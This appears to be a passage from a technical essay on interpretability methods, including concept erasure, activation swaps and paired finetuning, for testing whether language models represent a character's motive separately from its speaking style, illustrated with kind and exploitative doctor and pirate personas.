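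Erasure can also show whether a model uses a motive. If researchers erased the motive while the model played the exploitative doctor, the doctor should stop favouring insured patients but keep his bedside manner. Gilg and colleagues ran a weaker test when they deleted the preference vector, because a new probe could still read preferences from what remained. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that deleting a direction is equivalent to LEACE only if the activations have an average of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction.

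Such tests also need a control, since almost any interference makes a network worse. An experiment in *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. With a cruder method of erasure, the error rose to 3.24. Using only the cruder method would have led to an overestimate of how much the model relies on parts of speech.

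### Subtracting averages

Erasing each property in turn has a precedent in research on grammar and meaning. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) worked mainly with the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. To capture a sentence's syntax, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" for "We must carefully observe the rules". To capture its meaning, they averaged the activations of its translations into six languages. They then removed the component of the sentence's activation along one of these averages.

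Two probes tested the results. One identified a sentence's sequence of parts of speech, and the other checked whether the sentence's paraphrase was among its three nearest neighbours. The table gives the best score from any layer.

| What they removed | Syntax identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's syntax average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
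| Another sentence's meaning average | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sentence's syntax average | 0.81 | 0.85 |

By these measures, syntax and meaning are largely separable. But in a broader comparison of which sentences were close to each other, removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with the same syntax, while removing syntax noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax contains some information that meaning depends on, such as where each noun stands in relation to the verb. The representations of what a character wants and how the character sounds could be asymmetric in the same way, so researchers should erase each in turn.

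Researchers could adapt the method by averaging the activations for kind lawyers, kind sailors and kind teachers. Over enough trades, the surface effects should roughly cancel out, leaving the mean shared by all characters plus the motive effect. They would need to subtract that mean before removing the result from the kind doctor's activations. Similarly, averaging the activations for kind and exploitative pirates would give a surface average for pirates.

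However, syntax and meaning don't correspond exactly to surface and motive. A translation preserves both the speaker's motive and the topic, so both would be part of what Acevedo and colleagues call meaning. Their sentences had at most ten words, too short to show a pattern of choices, and they didn't test how the removals affected text the model wrote.

### Giving a pirate the doctor's motive

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a model on one input but replace some of its activations with those from another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that component probably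 matters for recalling where landmarks are.

It is also possible to swap values along just one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and a and b are the activations for two inputs, the new activation for the second input is

b′ = b + (v · a − v · b) v

This gives b the same position along v as a and leaves the rest of b unchanged.

To make the exploitative pirate kind, researchers could first replace his motive reading of −1.5 with the kind pirate's reading of 1.0. This would check that the method works, but it would succeed even if the model represented kindness differently in pirates than in other characters. Copying the kind doctor's reading of 2.0 would be more informative. If motive and manner are separable, the pirate should then refuse the rich merchant who is in no danger and escort the poor one who is, while still saying "arr". A small change in manner wouldn't be surprising,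 because his new reading would be 1.0 higher than a kind pirate's normally is.

If motive occupies several directions, researchers have to find them. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates and then reversing the rotation has the effect a hypothesis predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a version that also learns how many coordinates to swap. The usual score, defined in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), is the proportion of swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

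For these characters, the hypothesis is that motive determines choices and surface determines style. A swap should count as a success only if the pirate makes the kind choice and still talks like a pirate. If the search rewarded only the right choice, it might find directions that turn him into a doctor. Testing the directions on occupations not used in the search would also show whether they generalize.

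In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) ran a similar experiment on meaning and wording in nine models of 4 to 16 billion parameters. They looked for directions along which activations varied a lot when a sentence's meaning changed but little when only its wording did. Then they replaced a sentence's position along these directions with another sentence's and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, with 0 meaning no change. The change was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning but came from the same group of related sentences, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it was unrelated.

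The same method could find directions that vary with motive among doctors but stay nearly constant between kind doctors and kind pirates. But Dasgupta and colleagues measured how much the output changed, not whether it matched the new meaning. They also found a different set of directions for each group of sentences. Swapping the rest of the activation affected the output even between paraphrases, which suggests that some meaning remained there. A test of motive should therefore include the opposite swap, which keeps the exploitative pirate's motive component and replaces the rest of his activation with the kind doctor's. If motive and voice are separable, the pirate should then sound like a doctor but still favour the rich.

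### The same doctor, trained in two ways

The documents that gave the trading dispatchers their motives also differed in topic and vocabulary, but the crossed design could remove that difference. Researchers would train two copies of a model on a doctor's decisions about sick insured patients and healthy uninsured patients, because the kind doctor and the exploitative doctor make the same decisions about them. One copy would also train on the kind pirate's decisions about all four types of merchant, and the other on the exploitative pirate's. The two sets of pirate texts would contain the same words.

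The researchers would then have both copies play the doctor and ask them about a healthy insured patient. If the second copy ordered a scan and the first didn't, the pirate's motive would have spread to a character whose training decisions were the same in both copies. The researchers would also run both copies on identical text about the patients on whom the doctors agree, and check whether the difference in activations lies along the original model's motive direction. Any two training runs produce somewhat different networks, so the researchers would need a comparison with copies that learned the same motive from the examples in a different order.

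If the motive doesn't spread, its representation could still be separable, because the model may have learned only that pirates are greedy. Researchers could use the four-way readings to predict the result before training. A small interaction in the original model would suggest that doctors and pirates share a representation of motive, and training on one should then affect the other more. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a similar test, which trains models on one value at a time, measures how their adherence to other values changes, and checks whether value representations could have predicted those changes before training. Researchers could also add an inoculation prompt to the pirate texts to see whether it stops the spread.

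### How these tests could mislead

Even if the prompt leaves out words like "greedy", a model that reasons in writing before it answers may call the doctor greedy, and a probe could then detect the word. Researchers can avoid this by recording activations before the model writes anything. They should also avoid telling the model to exploit people, because its choices might then show only that it follows instructions.

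Researchers also can't settle the question by asking the model what a character wants. In Wu and Shi's study, the model's ratings of the physician's sense of duty were 0.49 to 0.64 higher than the probe's readings whenever he reported his colleague. Wu and Shi interpret this gap as the model amplifying the motive when it answers. Their probes also have a limitation. The model was judging the physician rather than playing him, so the probes read a motive it attributed to him, not one guiding its own output.

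As with Gemma's preference vector, the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where it affects the model's output. *LEACE* reports that erasing parts of speech in BERT did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes detect them best in earlier layers. Researchers should intervene on several layers before concluding that a model doesn't use a character's motive.

A successful swap can also be misleading, as Makelov and colleagues show. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for kind characters and −1 for exploitative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second would make a character choose kindly if it were positive, but it is 0 for every character. Neither coordinate explains the model's normal choices, yet if v points equally along both, copying the kind character's position along v moves the exploitative character from (−1, 0) to (0, 1).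 The second coordinate is now positive, so he chooses kindly through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results, than inside a layer's own calculations. Researchers could also check whether the activations after a swap resemble any that occur naturally.

Steering can damage the output in a way that resembles a change of motive. Suppose an exploitative doctor always orders a scan for the healthy insured patient. If strong steering makes the model answer at random, he will order it only half the time and seem kinder. The patients on whom both doctors agree can be used to check for this, because a real change of motive should not change those decisions, while random answers would get half of them wrong. Steering can also affect several motives at once. When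 Wu and Shi steered against the model's high rating of duty, the rating came down only after the other motives had overshot human levels.

Linear methods may also miss a motive that the model stores in a more complicated form, just as they can't determine from two coin tosses whether the results match. After LEACE, a non-linear probe may still recover what a linear one can't. But allowing any method makes the test too easy to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible translation can match any neural network to any algorithm. Researchers could therefore find a separate motive component in a model that doesn't have one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that there is no principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. Fixing the limit before the experiment and testing on unfamiliar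 trades would reduce the risk of a false finding but wouldn't solve the problem.

Small models are the easiest to study, but they may be unable to infer a motive from four decisions. If a model can't predict whom the exploitative doctor will scan next, its activations can't show whether motive is separable, so researchers should test this ability first. Acevedo and colleagues' results were qualitatively similar in models with 7 and 12 billion parameters, but preference steering worked far better in Gemma than in the larger Qwen model, so findings about motives may change less predictably with model size than findings about grammar. Outside researchers also can't read the activations of the most capable commercial models. Wu and Shi could compare the ratings of four Claude models with Gemma's, but could read activations only in Gemma.
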